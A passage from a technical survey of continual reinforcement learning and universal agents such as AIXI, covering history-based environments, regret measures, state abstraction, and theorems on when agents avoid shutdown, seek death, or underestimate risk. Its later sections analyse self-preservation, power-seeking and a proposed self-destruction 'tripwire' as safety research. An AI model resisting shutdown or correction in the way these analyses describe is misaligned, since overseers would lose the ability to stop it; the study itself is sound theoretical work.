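Earlier definitions focused on the environment. Mark Ring, whose 1994 thesis first posed the problem, later proposed studying agents that receive only a stream of observations from an unrestricted environment. This setting is close to the history-based model, and Abel and colleagues say their emphasis on histories comes from general reinforcement learning. They add to Ring's proposal a criterion for when an agent has stopped learning.

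*Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020), by Khimya Khetarpal and colleagues, instead lets the environment change with time. It starts from a partially observable Markov decision process and allows each of its parts to vary, including the states, actions and rewards. As *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) explains, the "scope" of the change is the set of parts that vary, and most existing work varies only the rewards and the rules for moving between states. A history-based environment can represent all these changes, because the length of the history gives the current time step. An environment whose rules stay the same can also appear to change if the agent sees too little of it.

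*Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) says that an agent should maximise average reward over an infinite future while staying within a limit on computation. This objective requires neither a basis nor a changing world. The paper also defines environments on histories, but the probabilities express what the agent's designer believes. For example, if a coin has an unknown but fixed bias, and every bias is equally likely at first, then after three heads and one tail the probability of another head is 4/6. This probability depends on the history even though the coin doesn't change.

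The limit on computation explains why learning may never end. With unlimited resources, an agent in an unchanging world could in principle learn everything it needs and then stop. An agent that can store only a map of its immediate surroundings has to keep redrawing it as it travels, even if the landscape never changes. Kumar and colleagues conclude that such an agent typically keeps losing some reward compared with one that has full knowledge. Forgetting information does no harm if the agent will never have a use for it again.

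This gives a way to score agents, while Abel and colleagues give a way to classify problems. The score depends on how one measures computation and on the designer's beliefs, but not on a basis. The two approaches are compatible, and Abel and colleagues suggest that a basis is limited because real agents have limited memory and computing power.

The latest proposal, *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026), adds three practical conditions to the 2023 definition. The agent must have one uninterrupted lifetime, keep learning throughout it, and get no signal when its task changes. The paper rules out resets because they can restore used-up resources or rescue an agent from a bad situation. It also lists ten desirable properties, including long-term memory, active sensing and planning. Meinert and colleagues know of no published evaluation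 that shows all ten in one agent, and they say that having all ten would still not prove that an agent is a continual learner.

### Judging an agent by the worlds it enters

Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* that four habits hold the field back: modelling environments as Markov decision processes, aiming for a fixed final policy, scoring agents by expected total reward, and testing them in environments that restart. They replace the Markov decision process with the "history process", which is the history-based environment of Abel and colleagues with finite sets of actions and observations. They also change the measure of success from expected total reward to "deviation regret".

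After any history h, the rest of the interaction is an environment in its own right, given by

eₕ(h′, a) = e(hh′, a).

An agent thus enters a new world at every step. A deviation φ is a systematic change to the agent's policy, such as replacing it with a fixed policy or changing its action in one situation. The regret after T steps is

ρ = (1/T) · Σₜ [return from step t with φ − return from step t without φ],

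where each return is an expected discounted sum of rewards over a chosen horizon. If the regret approaches zero for every deviation in some set, the agent is adapting well relative to that set.

Deviation regret ignores reward that the agent has already lost by exploring, as an example with two states shows. The agent can stay or switch. Staying gives a reward of 1 per step in state 1 and 2 per step in state 2, switching gives −10, and the discount factor is 1/2. Staying forever is therefore worth 2 in state 1 and 4 in state 2. Suppose the agent starts in state 2, explores, and ends up in state 1. Switching back is worth −10 + ½ · 4 = −8, which is less than 2, so it should stay. Ordinary comparisons would count the lost reward against the agent forever, while deviation regret measures only how well it does from its current situation.

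This matters for survival because a single fatal mistake adds a bounded amount to the sum, and dividing by T shrinks that amount towards zero. If nothing the agent does after the mistake matters, it has no further regret. Elelimy and colleagues consider the objection that their measure may encourage agents to reach places where learning is impossible. They suggest slowly lengthening the horizon so that an agent in such a place has reason to leave, but this doesn't help if there is no way out.

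Their theorems concern estimating the regret from experience. With a finite horizon, the estimate approaches the true regret in any environment if the agent gives every action at least a fixed positive probability c at each step. The method reweights the rewards the agent received by how likely the deviation was to produce the same actions. With c = 0.1 and a horizon of ten steps, a single weight can reach 10¹⁰. The condition is also dangerous for an agent that can die. If a fatal action is available at every step and c is 0.001, the chance of surviving 1,000 steps is at most 37%.

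Elelimy and colleagues also trained ten agents for 50 million steps each with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, on a simulated swimmer that never resets. After 20 million steps, all ten had stopped learning successfully. They then took saved copies of each agent's network from different points in training, picked the best, and estimated what it would have earned from various points in the agent's history. It would almost always have earned more than the failing agent. The network could therefore represent a better policy, and the fault lay in the learning. A falling reward would have revealed the failure but not this cause. The experiment covers only one algorithm in one environment.

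Elelimy and colleagues concede that deviation regret can't rank agents, because different agents' actions can lead them into different situations. In their example, the first move leads either to endless rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always plays rock, or to endless Go against a strong player. An agent that happens to choose rock-paper-scissors will earn more reward than an excellent learner that chooses Go, even though neither had any information on which to base the choice.

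### Ergodicity and irreversible change

Elelimy and colleagues argue against Markov decision processes partly by criticizing ergodicity, a family of assumptions under which an agent's long-run results don't depend on where it starts. One version requires that the agent can get from every state to every other. They consider this unrealistic because nobody can return to an earlier moment in the real world, and they say that continual learning is unnecessary in environments where it does hold.

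In reply, Rojas and Lee (2025) prove in *Ergodic Risk Measures* that, under the 2023 definition, a continual problem may or may not have an ergodic environment. Their ergodic example has one state and two actions, and the better action alternates forever, much like the two levers. Their non-ergodic example has two states, and the agent starts in one at random and can never move to the other. The best action in each state keeps changing.

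The theorem is correct, but the first example is continual only because of its basis. One could describe the lever machine with 200 states, one for each step of its cycle. This environment is also ergodic, and a fixed policy that assigns a lever to each state is optimal. If the basis contains that policy, the problem isn't continual. Rojas and Lee thus show that ergodicity and continual learning are logically compatible, but not that real environments are ergodic, an assumption that Elelimy and colleagues reject as unrealistic. An ergodic environment also has no permanent shutdown, because the agent can always get back to every state.

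### Deployed systems

Behdin and colleagues apply these ideas to systems already in use. Most such systems learn before release and then stay fixed until engineers retrain them. They argue that an agent faces a continual problem if it is too limited to find an optimal policy but still receives a reward signal after release. They give four reasons why its situation keeps changing: its own actions alter the environment, the environment changes by itself, people revise the goals, and the agent meets things that were not in its training.

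One example from Behdin and colleagues is Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers and handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers collect feedback and update the model every one and a half to two hours. The system showed 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Another example is a system at the ride-hailing company Lyft that learns while matching drivers to riders and brought in over $30 million a year in additional revenue. Behdin and colleagues report no comparison between either system and a frozen copy of itself, so the figures show that continual learning can work commercially but not how much of the gain it caused.

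For their argument, it also isn't enough that the basis contains no optimal policy. Suppose the basis consists of "always left" and "always right", a key lies to the left, and an agent that has picked it up earns a reward at every step by going right. Neither policy is optimal, but the best agent can go left once and then right forever. It reaches the basis after one step, so the problem isn't continual. Settling permanently is a mistake because of the four sources of change, and whether they are strong enough is an empirical question for each system.

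Behdin and colleagues also discuss the objection that fixed policies are safer because engineers can test them exhaustively before release. They answer that fixed policies become unsafe too when their surroundings change, and recommend constant monitoring with a fallback policy. They warn against judging deployed agents by average reward, because irreversible failures and shutdowns make the long-run average depend on where the agent ends up.

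### Power-seeking and self-preservation

No published theorem appears to derive power-seeking or self-preservation from these definitions. The power-seeking theorems that Tarsney lists date from 2016 to 2023 and don't use agent bases. He formulates his own account in abstract decision theory.

The nearest result is in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025). Its agent can take an action called OFF, after which all rewards are 0. The paper proves that an optimal agent doesn't choose OFF when continuing has a higher value, and notes that the proof still works if histories replace the agent's beliefs about hidden states. This follows almost directly from the definition of "optimal". If every further step gave a reward of -1, the agent would choose OFF. The proof doesn't show for how many goals continuing is better, and it doesn't involve a basis or an endless search.

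The 2023 definition has a consequence for shutdown, though this is more a fact about the definition than about agents. Suppose a best agent has some chance, however small, of entering a permanent shutdown after which its actions affect neither observations nor rewards. Changing the agent to follow some base policy after shutdown leaves its expected reward the same, so it is still a best agent, but now it reaches the basis. The problem is therefore not continual, provided that the changed agent is among those available. So in a continual problem where such changed agents are available, no best agent risks permanent shutdown. But this may be because shutdown is impossible there. If every agent might break down for good, however unlikely that is at any one step, the definition doesn't count the problem as continual.

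A substantive theorem about survival or power would have to cover a class of goals. Turner and colleagues get such a class by shuffling a list of rewards, one for each state. In the 2023 definition of continual reinforcement learning, rewards depend on the latest action and observation, so finite sets of actions and observations also give a finite list of rewards. The door that opens on every third press has four entries. But shuffling the list is informative only if the environment has suitable symmetries, and an arbitrary history-based environment may have none.

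It would also need a notion of control. Thorstad explains that in Turner and colleagues' theorems, agents tend to avoid states that lead only back to themselves, because entering one removes every other option. Histories never repeat, so one would have to define lost options another way, for instance by how much future observations still depend on actions. A later paper by Abel and others, *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025), measures how much an agent's actions influence its observations. It proves that this influence trades off against the influence of observations on the agent, but it does not prove that agents seek influence over their observations.

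Finally, the theorem would have to specify a basis, meaning a set of reference policies, or hold for a wide range of them. Otherwise, changing the basis could make a claim that continual learners seek power false, even if the agents' behavior stayed the same.

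## Does dropping the state set prepare an agent for the unforeseen?

A designer who fixes a set of states has to anticipate every situation that matters. A history-based environment needs no such list, because every sequence of actions and percepts that the interface allows is a possible history. A policy therefore has a response to anything that can happen. How good that response is depends on what the framework still fixes in advance.

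### What stays fixed

AIXI's formula determines an action only after someone has chosen a finite set of actions, a finite set of percepts, a universal machine and a lifetime, as Hutter (2009) notes in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*. The action and percept sets make up the interface. Suppose an agent controls a computer through a keyboard with 100 keys and observes the screen. If someone connects a camera, the agent can use its pictures only if they appear on the screen. If a key breaks, the agent can still press it, but nothing happens. In 2000 Hutter expected the choice of interface to introduce no bias if the sets were simple enough, such as all strings of 2¹⁶ bits. A set that large can encode signals from many devices, but it is still fixed.

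The division into time steps is also fixed. If a warning appears on the screen and vanishes between two percepts, the agent can't react to it.

The last fixed element is the class of environments that the agent considers possible. *A Model-Free Universal AI* defines AIXI for any countable class with positive weights, so the designer chooses the class. The usual choice includes every computable environment, but every agent built so far uses a far narrower class.

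### New options without new actions

The keyboard allows 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ different strings of ten keystrokes. Typing one string per second, the agent would need more than three trillion years to try them all. Most do nothing useful. But if the agent installs a program, some strings that used to produce an error message will start the program, and others will give it commands. The agent then has more options, although its set of actions is the same.

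A model with a fixed set of states can represent how installing a program changes the effect of later keystrokes only if the designer included states in which the program is installed. The history-based model does so automatically, because e can give different predictions for the same keystrokes depending on whether the history contains the installation.

The agent still has to learn what changed. Suppose it has typed a certain command many times and always seen an error message. Hypothesis A predicts an error forever, while hypothesis B predicts an error until a program is installed and a new window afterwards. If B takes ten more bits to write down, A starts with odds of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1, and the odds haven't changed because both have predicted every error equally well. Now the agent installs the program and types the command. If A gives a new window a probability of one in a million, B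 gives it one half, and there are no other hypotheses, the agent expects a new window with a probability of about 1 in 2,000. When the window appears, the odds shift by a factor of 500,000, to nearly 500 to 1 in favour of B.

In this framework, a novel event is thus a percept that the leading hypotheses predicted badly. The agent can recover quickly only because B was in its class from the start. The speed also depends on B's weight. If B were 100 bits longer than A, it would take six surprises of this size for B to overtake A. And if the first surprise comes from an irreversible mistake, the agent learns too late to avoid it.

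### Which histories count as alike?

Since histories never recur, the agent can't go back to one and try a different string. The lack of recurrence also weakens the Bellman equation. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the equation constrains the values of states because the same states appear on both sides. With histories, the right-hand side always refers to longer histories than the left, as Hutter (2014) points out in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*.

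The agent must therefore treat some different histories as alike, and the framework doesn't determine which. In 2000 Hutter saw no obvious universal similarity relation on histories that would effectively shrink the set of states. *Feature Reinforcement Learning* (Hutter, 2009) explains why similarity has to depend on context. Someone driving a car can ignore tiny differences between two images, but someone buying a painting needs them to tell an original from a copy. A summary that kept every detail that could ever matter would be as long as the history.

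AIXI relies on its prior for this. An agent with limited computing power needs a method that takes less computation. In practice, that means learning a summary of the history, and the values of that summary are states.

### How practical agents bring states back

Feature reinforcement learning searches for a function Φ that maps each history to one of a small number of states. Hutter scores each candidate Φ by the number of bits needed to encode the sequence of states, given the actions, plus the number needed to encode the rewards, given the states and actions. Lower scores are better.

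Suppose an agent faces the door that opens on every third press. It presses or waits at random for 1,000 steps and gets a reward of 1 whenever the door opens. If Φ keeps only the last observation, about 417 steps will be presses after a closed door. About 40% of these open the door, and encoding each outcome takes 0.97 bits, for a total of over 400 bits. If Φ counts the presses modulo 3, the current state and action determine both the next state and the reward, so only the transition table has to be encoded, which takes less than 100 bits. The criterion therefore selects the count as the state, even though nobody supplied it.

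However, the search can evaluate Φ only on past data. Before the agent installs its first program, a feature that records installations explains nothing and adds to the cost, so the search will leave it out. After the surprise, the agent can choose a better Φ if it has kept the full history and its list of candidate maps includes one.

Theorems about choosing among maps also require at least one map to be right, meaning that it produces a Markov decision process. In *Optimal Regret Bounds for Selecting the State Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, Maillard, Nguyen and colleagues (2013) give the agent several maps, only some of which are right. Compared with an agent that knows the best of these from the start and acts optimally in it, their algorithm loses reward of the order of √T over T steps, where earlier methods lost T^(2/3). For a million steps, ignoring constants, that is 1,000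 instead of 10,000. Even an algorithm that is given the right map must learn how to act and can't do better than √T, so not knowing which map is right adds little to the loss.

Hutter later proved that a small set of states always exists in principle. For any history-based environment, there is a map to a finite Markov decision process whose best policy comes within ε of the best possible value, and the number of states is at most

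(3 / (ε(1 − γ)³))^|A|,

where |A| is the number of actions. Here values are unscaled, so with rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9 they can reach 10. For ε = 1 and two actions, the bound is nine million states, however complicated the environment. For the keyboard's 100 actions, it exceeds 10³⁴⁷.

The map groups histories together when each action has nearly the same optimal value in all of them. Hutter acknowledges that this is circular, since an agent that knew these values would already know how to act. He considers the theorem useful because it shows that a good summary doesn't need to be a Markov state, so a learning algorithm can search a wider range of maps. The theorem doesn't help an agent find the right map before a surprise.

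Another approach assumes that the agent's states are too limited for its environment. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021) compares such an agent with a reference class of policies instead of the best possible policy, because assessing the best policies in a complex environment can take arbitrarily long, or forever. The paper's bounds depend on how long the policies in the reference class take to assess. As the agent gathers experience, it can compete with policies that take longer to assess.

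### Context trees

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) gives the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI. Its agent writes actions and percepts as bits. Its models are trees that predict the next bit from a limited number of the most recent bits. A technique called context tree weighting computes an exact mixture over all such trees, with more weight on smaller ones. To plan, the agent samples possible futures instead of examining all of them.

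The agent came close to optimal play on eight small test problems. In one, a tiger waits behind one of two doors, and the agent can listen before it opens one. For this problem, the agent needed 25,000 steps of experience and simulated 25,000 futures before each decision, which took 10.6 seconds. Veness and colleagues also tested the agent on a version of the video game Pacman with about 10⁶⁰ underlying states, where it could sense only its immediate surroundings. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts.

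In Veness and colleagues' version of Pac-Man, the agent didn't learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, which makes them vulnerable in the original game. This is a case of old actions acquiring a new effect, and one bit of the agent's observation showed whether the pill was active. But the failure may not mean much, because the rewards they list include none for catching a ghost.

The agent's memory is a more serious limit. In Pacman, each step takes 26 bits and the trees predict from at most the last 96 bits, which is fewer than four steps. Anything older can affect predictions only through the statistics stored in the trees. An agent like this using a computer would soon be unable to tell whether it had installed a program, unless the screen kept showing it. Veness and colleagues say the agent will do poorly wherever such trees can't predict well, and that expecting it to cope with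 real images or sound is unrealistic.

### An epidemic on an email network

Logical state abstractions let the agent use information from further back in its history. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng, 2022) builds the state from the answers to a chosen set of predicates, which are yes-or-no questions about the whole history, such as whether the observed infection rate is above a certain level. Context trees then predict the next state and reward.

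The agent was tested on a simulated epidemic in a contact network of 1,133 people and 5,451 connections, taken from email data. Each person was susceptible, exposed, infectious or recovered, and had one of three levels of immunity, which allows about 10¹²²² combinations. The agent didn't see any of this directly. At each step it received a positive, negative or missing test result for each person. It could do nothing, quarantine some share of the best-connected people for one step, or vaccinate a group of them, with 11 actions in total. Each positive test reduced the reward. Quarantine reduced it by 1 per person and vaccination by 0.5, and ending the epidemic added 2 per person.

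The agent started with 1,489 predicates and used a selection procedure to keep those that helped predict rewards. When vaccines were weak, it learned to quarantine people almost all the time and ended the epidemic quickly. When vaccines were strong, it mostly vaccinated and used quarantine only occasionally. U-Tree and PARSS, two older methods that build states by repeatedly splitting them, had the same predicates but failed to improve. The agent also failed to improve when a random forest, a standard selection method, chose its predicates. Much of its success therefore came from choosing the right predicates.

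The agent never learned that vaccinating someone more than twice brings no further benefit. Yang-Zhao and colleagues explain that the predicates didn't contain enough information to express this. If vaccinating had helped in a certain state, the agent would vaccinate every time it returned there, even if it had already done so many times. The number of past vaccinations was in the history but not in the agent's summary of it. More experience would not have corrected this, because it could only change the agent's estimates for the states it had.

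### When the true environment is missing

The vaccination error is a failure of realizability. The theorem on prediction from AIXI's section has a more general form, which Veness and colleagues prove for any countable class. Over n steps, the expected total squared error of the mixture is at most

min [ln(1/w(ρ)) + Dₙ(μ‖ρ)],

where the minimum runs over all candidates ρ in the class. The first term is small if ρ has a high initial weight. The second measures how much worse ρ predicts the first n percepts than the true environment μ does. If μ is in the class, choosing ρ = μ makes the second term zero, so the total error stays finite forever. If every candidate keeps predicting worse than μ, the second term can grow without limit and the theorem no longer guarantees that the errors die out.

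For example, suppose a door opens with probability 1/2 at each press, but the agent considers only two possible probabilities, 0.4 and 0.8, with equal initial weights. After 100 presses and 50 openings, the odds favor 0.4 over 0.8 by about 640 million to 1. The agent is almost certain that the probability is 0.4, which is false, and more data will only make it more certain. If each press subtracts 0.45 from the agent's reward and each opening adds 1, pressing gains 0.05 on average, but the agent expects to lose 0.05 and stops pressing.

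With candidates 0.4 and 0.6, the agent never settles on either. Each opening multiplies the odds for 0.6 by 1.5 and each failure divides them by 1.5, so the odds follow a random walk. If the agent keeps pressing, it will become nearly certain of one candidate, then of the other, over and over.

Veness and colleagues point out that if the mixture predicts badly, the class contains no good model. Bad predictions could therefore serve as a warning, but an agent can't always tell a bad model from a noisy world. Even an agent that knows a coin is fair will guess about half the tosses wrong. The agent also can't tell from bad predictions which model is missing.

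AIXI avoids the problem in any computable environment, but it is itself uncomputable. Genewein and colleagues caution that brute-force approximations would need very rapidly growing computing resources for linear gains in intelligence.

Imprecise probability offers a different way out. A hypothesis no longer has to give one probability for every event. It can be a set of distributions, such as "the door opens with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6", or a rule that covers the door and leaves everything else open. The agent then chooses the policy with the best expected reward in the worst case within the set. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed this approach for agents that learn from histories, under the name infra-Bayesianism. Realizability becomes a weaker assumption, because one of the hypotheses has to be true of the environment but none has to describe it completely. (Related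 mathematics also gives another reading of the missing probability in semimeasures.)

Under this weaker assumption, an agent that believes the door opens with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 avoids false certainty. But it still won't press if each press subtracts 0.45 from its reward, because in the worst case it would lose 0.05 per press on average. And if its only hypothesis is that anything may happen, the worst case is the same for every policy, so it has no reason to prefer any action. The agent still needs hypotheses that are true but specific enough to guide its choices.

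### Adding possibilities later

An ordinary Bayesian agent can shift weight among its hypotheses but can't add one. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter, 2023) describes an agent that builds new models from predicates a human operator supplies while it is running. The agent weights a new model as if that model had predicted past rewards exactly as well as the whole mixture did. If the agent began with equal weights and hasn't removed any models, the new model gets an average weight, so a tenth model gets a tenth of the total.

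In the experiments, the agent replaced its lowest-weighted model every 4,000 steps. At first only 5% of a new model's predicates were informative, and this share rose by five percentage points with each replacement. The agent gave each new model a fresh weight, while a comparison agent reused the weight of the model being replaced. Over five runs, both learned to drive a simulated taxi and control the epidemic, but the agent with fresh weights improved faster, especially with the taxi. It was less stable than U-Tree at rock-paper-scissors, a small problem that needs only two predicates.

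Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter's theorem compares the agent with the best sequence of models that it received, and the bound on its error grows with the number of switches between models. But the expectation covers only histories that this sequence of models would generate, so the theorem doesn't cover an environment that none of the models describes. They also acknowledge that their method puts a huge burden of learning on the human expert, who has to supply any new ideas that the agent uses.

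Decision theorists have studied the same step without reference to AIXI. In Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø's theory of reverse Bayesianism, a person can discover a possibility that was not in their state space. The old possibilities then lose probability, but the ratios between them stay the same. If someone gives rain a probability of 0.6 and sunshine 0.4, then discovers snow and gives it 0.1, the probability of rain drops to 0.54 and that of sunshine to 0.36. The theory doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get. The rule of Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter also preserves the ratios among old models when it adds a new one, but it does specify the new model's share.

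Joseph Halpern, Nan Rong and Ashutosh Saxena have applied the idea of unawareness to reinforcement learning. Their agent knows only some of the actions in a Markov decision process and can spend time looking for others. Whether it can learn to act almost optimally depends on how quickly the chance of finding a new one shrinks with repeated attempts.

The agent at the keyboard knows every key, but it will never try more than a tiny fraction of its 10²⁰ strings, so it also has to find options that it doesn't know how to use. Unlike an agent that is unaware of an action, it can assign probabilities to what an untried string will do, but the accuracy of those probabilities depends on its prior or its summary of the past.

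## When does a universal agent avoid its own death?

A string that the agent at the keyboard has never typed might switch its computer off for good. AIXI's semimeasures can represent this because the probabilities they assign can sum to less than one. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, and proves what follows for agents that maximise reward.

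### Death as a missing percept

The semimeasure loss of an environment ν after a history h and an action a is

L(h, a) = 1 − Σₓ ν(x | h, a),

where the sum runs over all percepts x. If ν gives an open door probability 0.6 and a closed door 0.3, and no other percept is possible, the loss is 0.1. Martin and colleagues define this number as the probability that the agent dies at this step. A policy maps histories to actions, and without the latest percept there is no complete history to map, so the agent can't act again.

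The definition covers any pattern of risk, because for every sequence of death probabilities some semimeasure has exactly those losses. But it refers only to percepts. If someone switches a machine off and restarts it a year later, the agent receives its next percept as though no time had passed, so it hasn't died under this definition. Destroying the machine that runs the agent's code counts as death only if the percepts also stop.

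A more familiar way to model death is as a state that the agent can never leave. Since histories never recur, Martin and colleagues describe such a state through a death percept. Once the agent receives this percept, it receives the same one at every later step, whatever it does. The death percept includes a reward, which the modeller has to choose.

Theorem 5 connects the two models. For any semimeasure μ, there is a second environment that gives every ordinary percept the same probability as μ does and assigns the missing probability to a death percept, which has reward 0 and, once it occurs, repeats forever. In the door example, the probabilities become 0.6 for open, 0.3 for closed and 0.1 for death, which add up to 1. Every policy has the same value in both environments, because the death percepts add only zeros to the expected reward.

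An agent that plans with semimeasures therefore acts as if death gave reward 0 forever, although its definition doesn't specify a reward for death. Models with proper probabilities have no such default, so to represent death, their designer has to add the absorbing percept and choose its reward. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* similarly adds a symbol for "no percept" for prediction, which turns any semimeasure into a proper probability distribution.

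### Avoiding certain death, and seeking it

Theorem 7 concerns AIμ, the agent that knows its environment, when rewards are bounded and never negative. If an action has a loss of 1, no percept or reward can follow it, so its value is 0. Martin and colleagues assume that at least one other action has a nonzero value, since otherwise the agent has nothing to decide. Because rewards are never negative, that value must be positive, so AIμ doesn't take the fatal action.

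Theorem 8 covers the opposite case, in which all rewards are negative. Every action that leaves some chance of another percept then has a negative value. The fatal action is still worth 0, so AIμ takes it.

These results follow almost directly from the definitions, and they cover only death that is certain and immediate. In an example from Leike and Hutter's *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), death comes one step later. One action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends. The other gives a tiny reward ε, after which the environment continues forever with no further reward. An agent that maximises expected reward takes the first action and dies, even though no reward is negative. Theorem 7 doesn't apply because the agent still receives the percept with the reward of 1.

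AIXI never meets the condition in Theorem 7. Its universal mixture gives some weight to environments that match the history so far and continue after the supposedly fatal action, so the mixture's loss is always below 1. AIXI's choice therefore depends on how much weight its prior gives those environments. With a suitable dogmatic prior, described in the section on AIXI, a truly fatal action can be its only optimal choice.

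Neither theorem covers gaining resources or shows that an agent would resist people who want to switch it off. Martin and colleagues leave a full analysis of shutdown for other work. That analysis would have to show that shutdown ends the agent's percepts and that the agent can prevent it without giving up too much reward.

### The perilous environment

When probabilities add up to 1, adding a constant c to every reward raises the value of every policy by the same amount, so preferences don't change. An agent that can die receives c only while it lives, so the value of a policy rises by c times the agent's expected discounted lifetime under that policy. A positive c therefore adds more value to policies that keep the agent alive longer.

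The "perilous" environment in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, by Cole Wyeth and Hutter, has two actions. Action 1 pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but with probability 1/2 the interaction ends before the payment arrives. The reward at step t has weight 2^(−t), and these weights add up to 1, so always taking action 1 is worth 1. An agent that always takes action 2 receives its reward at step t with probability 2^(−t), so this policy is worth

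2 · (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3.

The safe policy is better, and no policy that switches between the actions beats it. The order of events matters because if action 2 gave its reward before the interaction could end, the agent would be certain to get its first reward, and the risky policy would be worth 4/3.

If we add c to both rewards, the safe policy, with a discounted lifetime of 1, has value 1 + c, and the risky policy, with a discounted lifetime of 1/3, has value (2 + c)/3. The values are equal at c = −1/2, and below that the risky policy is better.

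At c = −1 the rewards are 0 and 1, both within the standard range. The safe policy is then worth 0 and the risky one 1/3, so the agent accepts a 50% chance of death at every step. Non-negative rewards therefore keep the agent from choosing immediate, certain death under the conditions of Theorem 7, but not from taking a 50% risk of it. A large positive c makes the difference between rewards of 1 and 2 trivial, and the agent does little except prolong its life.

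The preference flips because the reward for death stays at 0 while the other rewards move. A designer can prevent this by adding an explicit death percept and shifting its reward by c too. With c = −1, the agent then receives −1 forever after death, the risky policy has value −1/3, and the safe policy still has value 0. So whether the agent avoids death depends on how its other rewards compare with the reward for death, which the designer sets, knowingly or not.

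Martin and colleagues suggest that this could serve as a safety "tripwire". An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so, ideally before it became dangerous, and nobody would need to specify or enforce a forbidden condition. They call the proposal tentative and acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk. The tripwire also works only if the agent expects its percepts to end when its machine is destroyed. If it expects an endless black screen with the same negative rewards, it gains nothing by destroying the machine.

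### When only endless histories count

An older definition of value makes survival matter even more. AIXI's planning formula weights the rewards on each path by the probability of the complete path, so a path that breaks off early contributes nothing, not even the rewards the agent has already collected. The Bellman equation does count those rewards. The two definitions agree for proper probabilities but can differ for semimeasures.

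*On the Computability of AIXI* says that with an infinite lifetime, the older value function "conditions on surviving forever". In the two-action example, taking a reward of 1 and dying now has value 0, because that history ends, while taking ε has value slightly above 0. The agent therefore gives up almost all the reward it could get to keep receiving percepts that carry no reward. In the perilous environment, always taking action 2 also has value 0, because the chance of surviving forever is zero.

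Leike and Hutter recommend the version that counts all rewards received, mainly because its values are easier to compute. They decline to debate whether environments really can end. Martin and colleagues use the same version for their theorems. The choice has a large effect on the agent's behaviour, so anyone making a claim about AIXI and survival has to specify the value function as well as the prior and the reward range.

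### What survivors come to believe

AIμ knows how dangerous its environment is, whereas AIXI has to infer it from a history in which it has always survived. Any risky environment μ has a normalised version, in which the percept probabilities are scaled up to sum to 1. The door's 0.6 and 0.3 become 2/3 and 1/3, which removes the 0.1 chance of death. Theorem 10 states that while AIXI survives, the weight it gives μ relative to the normalised version never rises.

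In the door example, an open door and a closed door are each 0.9 times as likely under μ, the risky environment, as under its normalised version, the safe one. Each step that the agent survives therefore multiplies the odds in favour of μ by 0.9. If AIXI starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the risky environment, the safe one becomes more probable after 66 steps. An agent in the risky environment has about one chance in a thousand of surviving that long.

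Martin and colleagues attribute this to an observation selection effect, which arises when the evidence depends on someone being there to observe it. Only the agent's death would favour μ over its normalised version, and the agent can't learn from that.

AIXI's reasoning is still correct. Suppose 100 agents start in the risky environment and 100 in the safe one. After one step, about 90 of the first group and all of the second are alive, so a survivor should give the risky environment a probability of 90/190, or 47%, which is what Bayes' rule gives from even odds. But the survivors in the risky environment underestimate the danger, and their estimate gets worse the longer they survive.

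By Theorem 11, if μ is computable, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step, given the actions it actually takes, tends to zero with probability 1. In the proof, the normalised environment, which is safe, is also in AIXI's class, so Solomonoff's error bound applies to it and AIXI's predictions converge to those of that environment.

The result is less alarming than the phrase "with probability 1" suggests. If the chance of death is 10% at every step, the agent will almost surely die, and the theorem's limit concerns only histories that together have probability zero. If the agent has a real chance of living forever, the true danger must shrink towards zero in almost all the histories where it does. The agent can therefore be seriously overconfident only during finite runs of luck, like the 66 steps above. This is consistent with *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*,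 which treats "no percept" as one more symbol and proves that a mixture's predictions almost surely converge to those of the true semimeasure if the class contains it.

An agent that avoids danger learns less about its own safety. In an example from Martin and colleagues, one action is always safe and the other, jumping off a cliff, is always fatal. If AIXI never jumps, the true environment and a version in which jumping is harmless predict the same percepts, so their relative weights never change. AIXI becomes certain that it will survive if it keeps taking the safe action, but it may still believe that a jump would kill it. If it instead had to cross a slightly dangerous bridge every day, each crossing it survived would make the bridge seem safer.

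### Agents that have to try everything

Some agents can't avoid trying actions that might destroy them. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents guaranteed to approach the best value still attainable in every computable environment. In these environments, the probabilities of the possible next percepts always sum to one, so percepts continue even after the agent is destroyed. The paper's theorem doesn't depend on which histories count as destruction.

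The theorem is that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event remains accessible if there keep being recognisable opportunities to cause it, and the same course of action would succeed at each one with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great many abilities to become unable to destroy itself.

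For the proof, suppose the agent has jumped n times and never jumps again, although it keeps returning to the cliff. Some other computable environment matches the true one exactly until the next jump, then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent would have the same history in both environments, so it would never make that jump in the second and would not be optimal there. It must therefore keep jumping. If each jump has at least a 1% chance of destroying it, the chance of surviving n jumps is at most 0.99ⁿ, which tends to zero.

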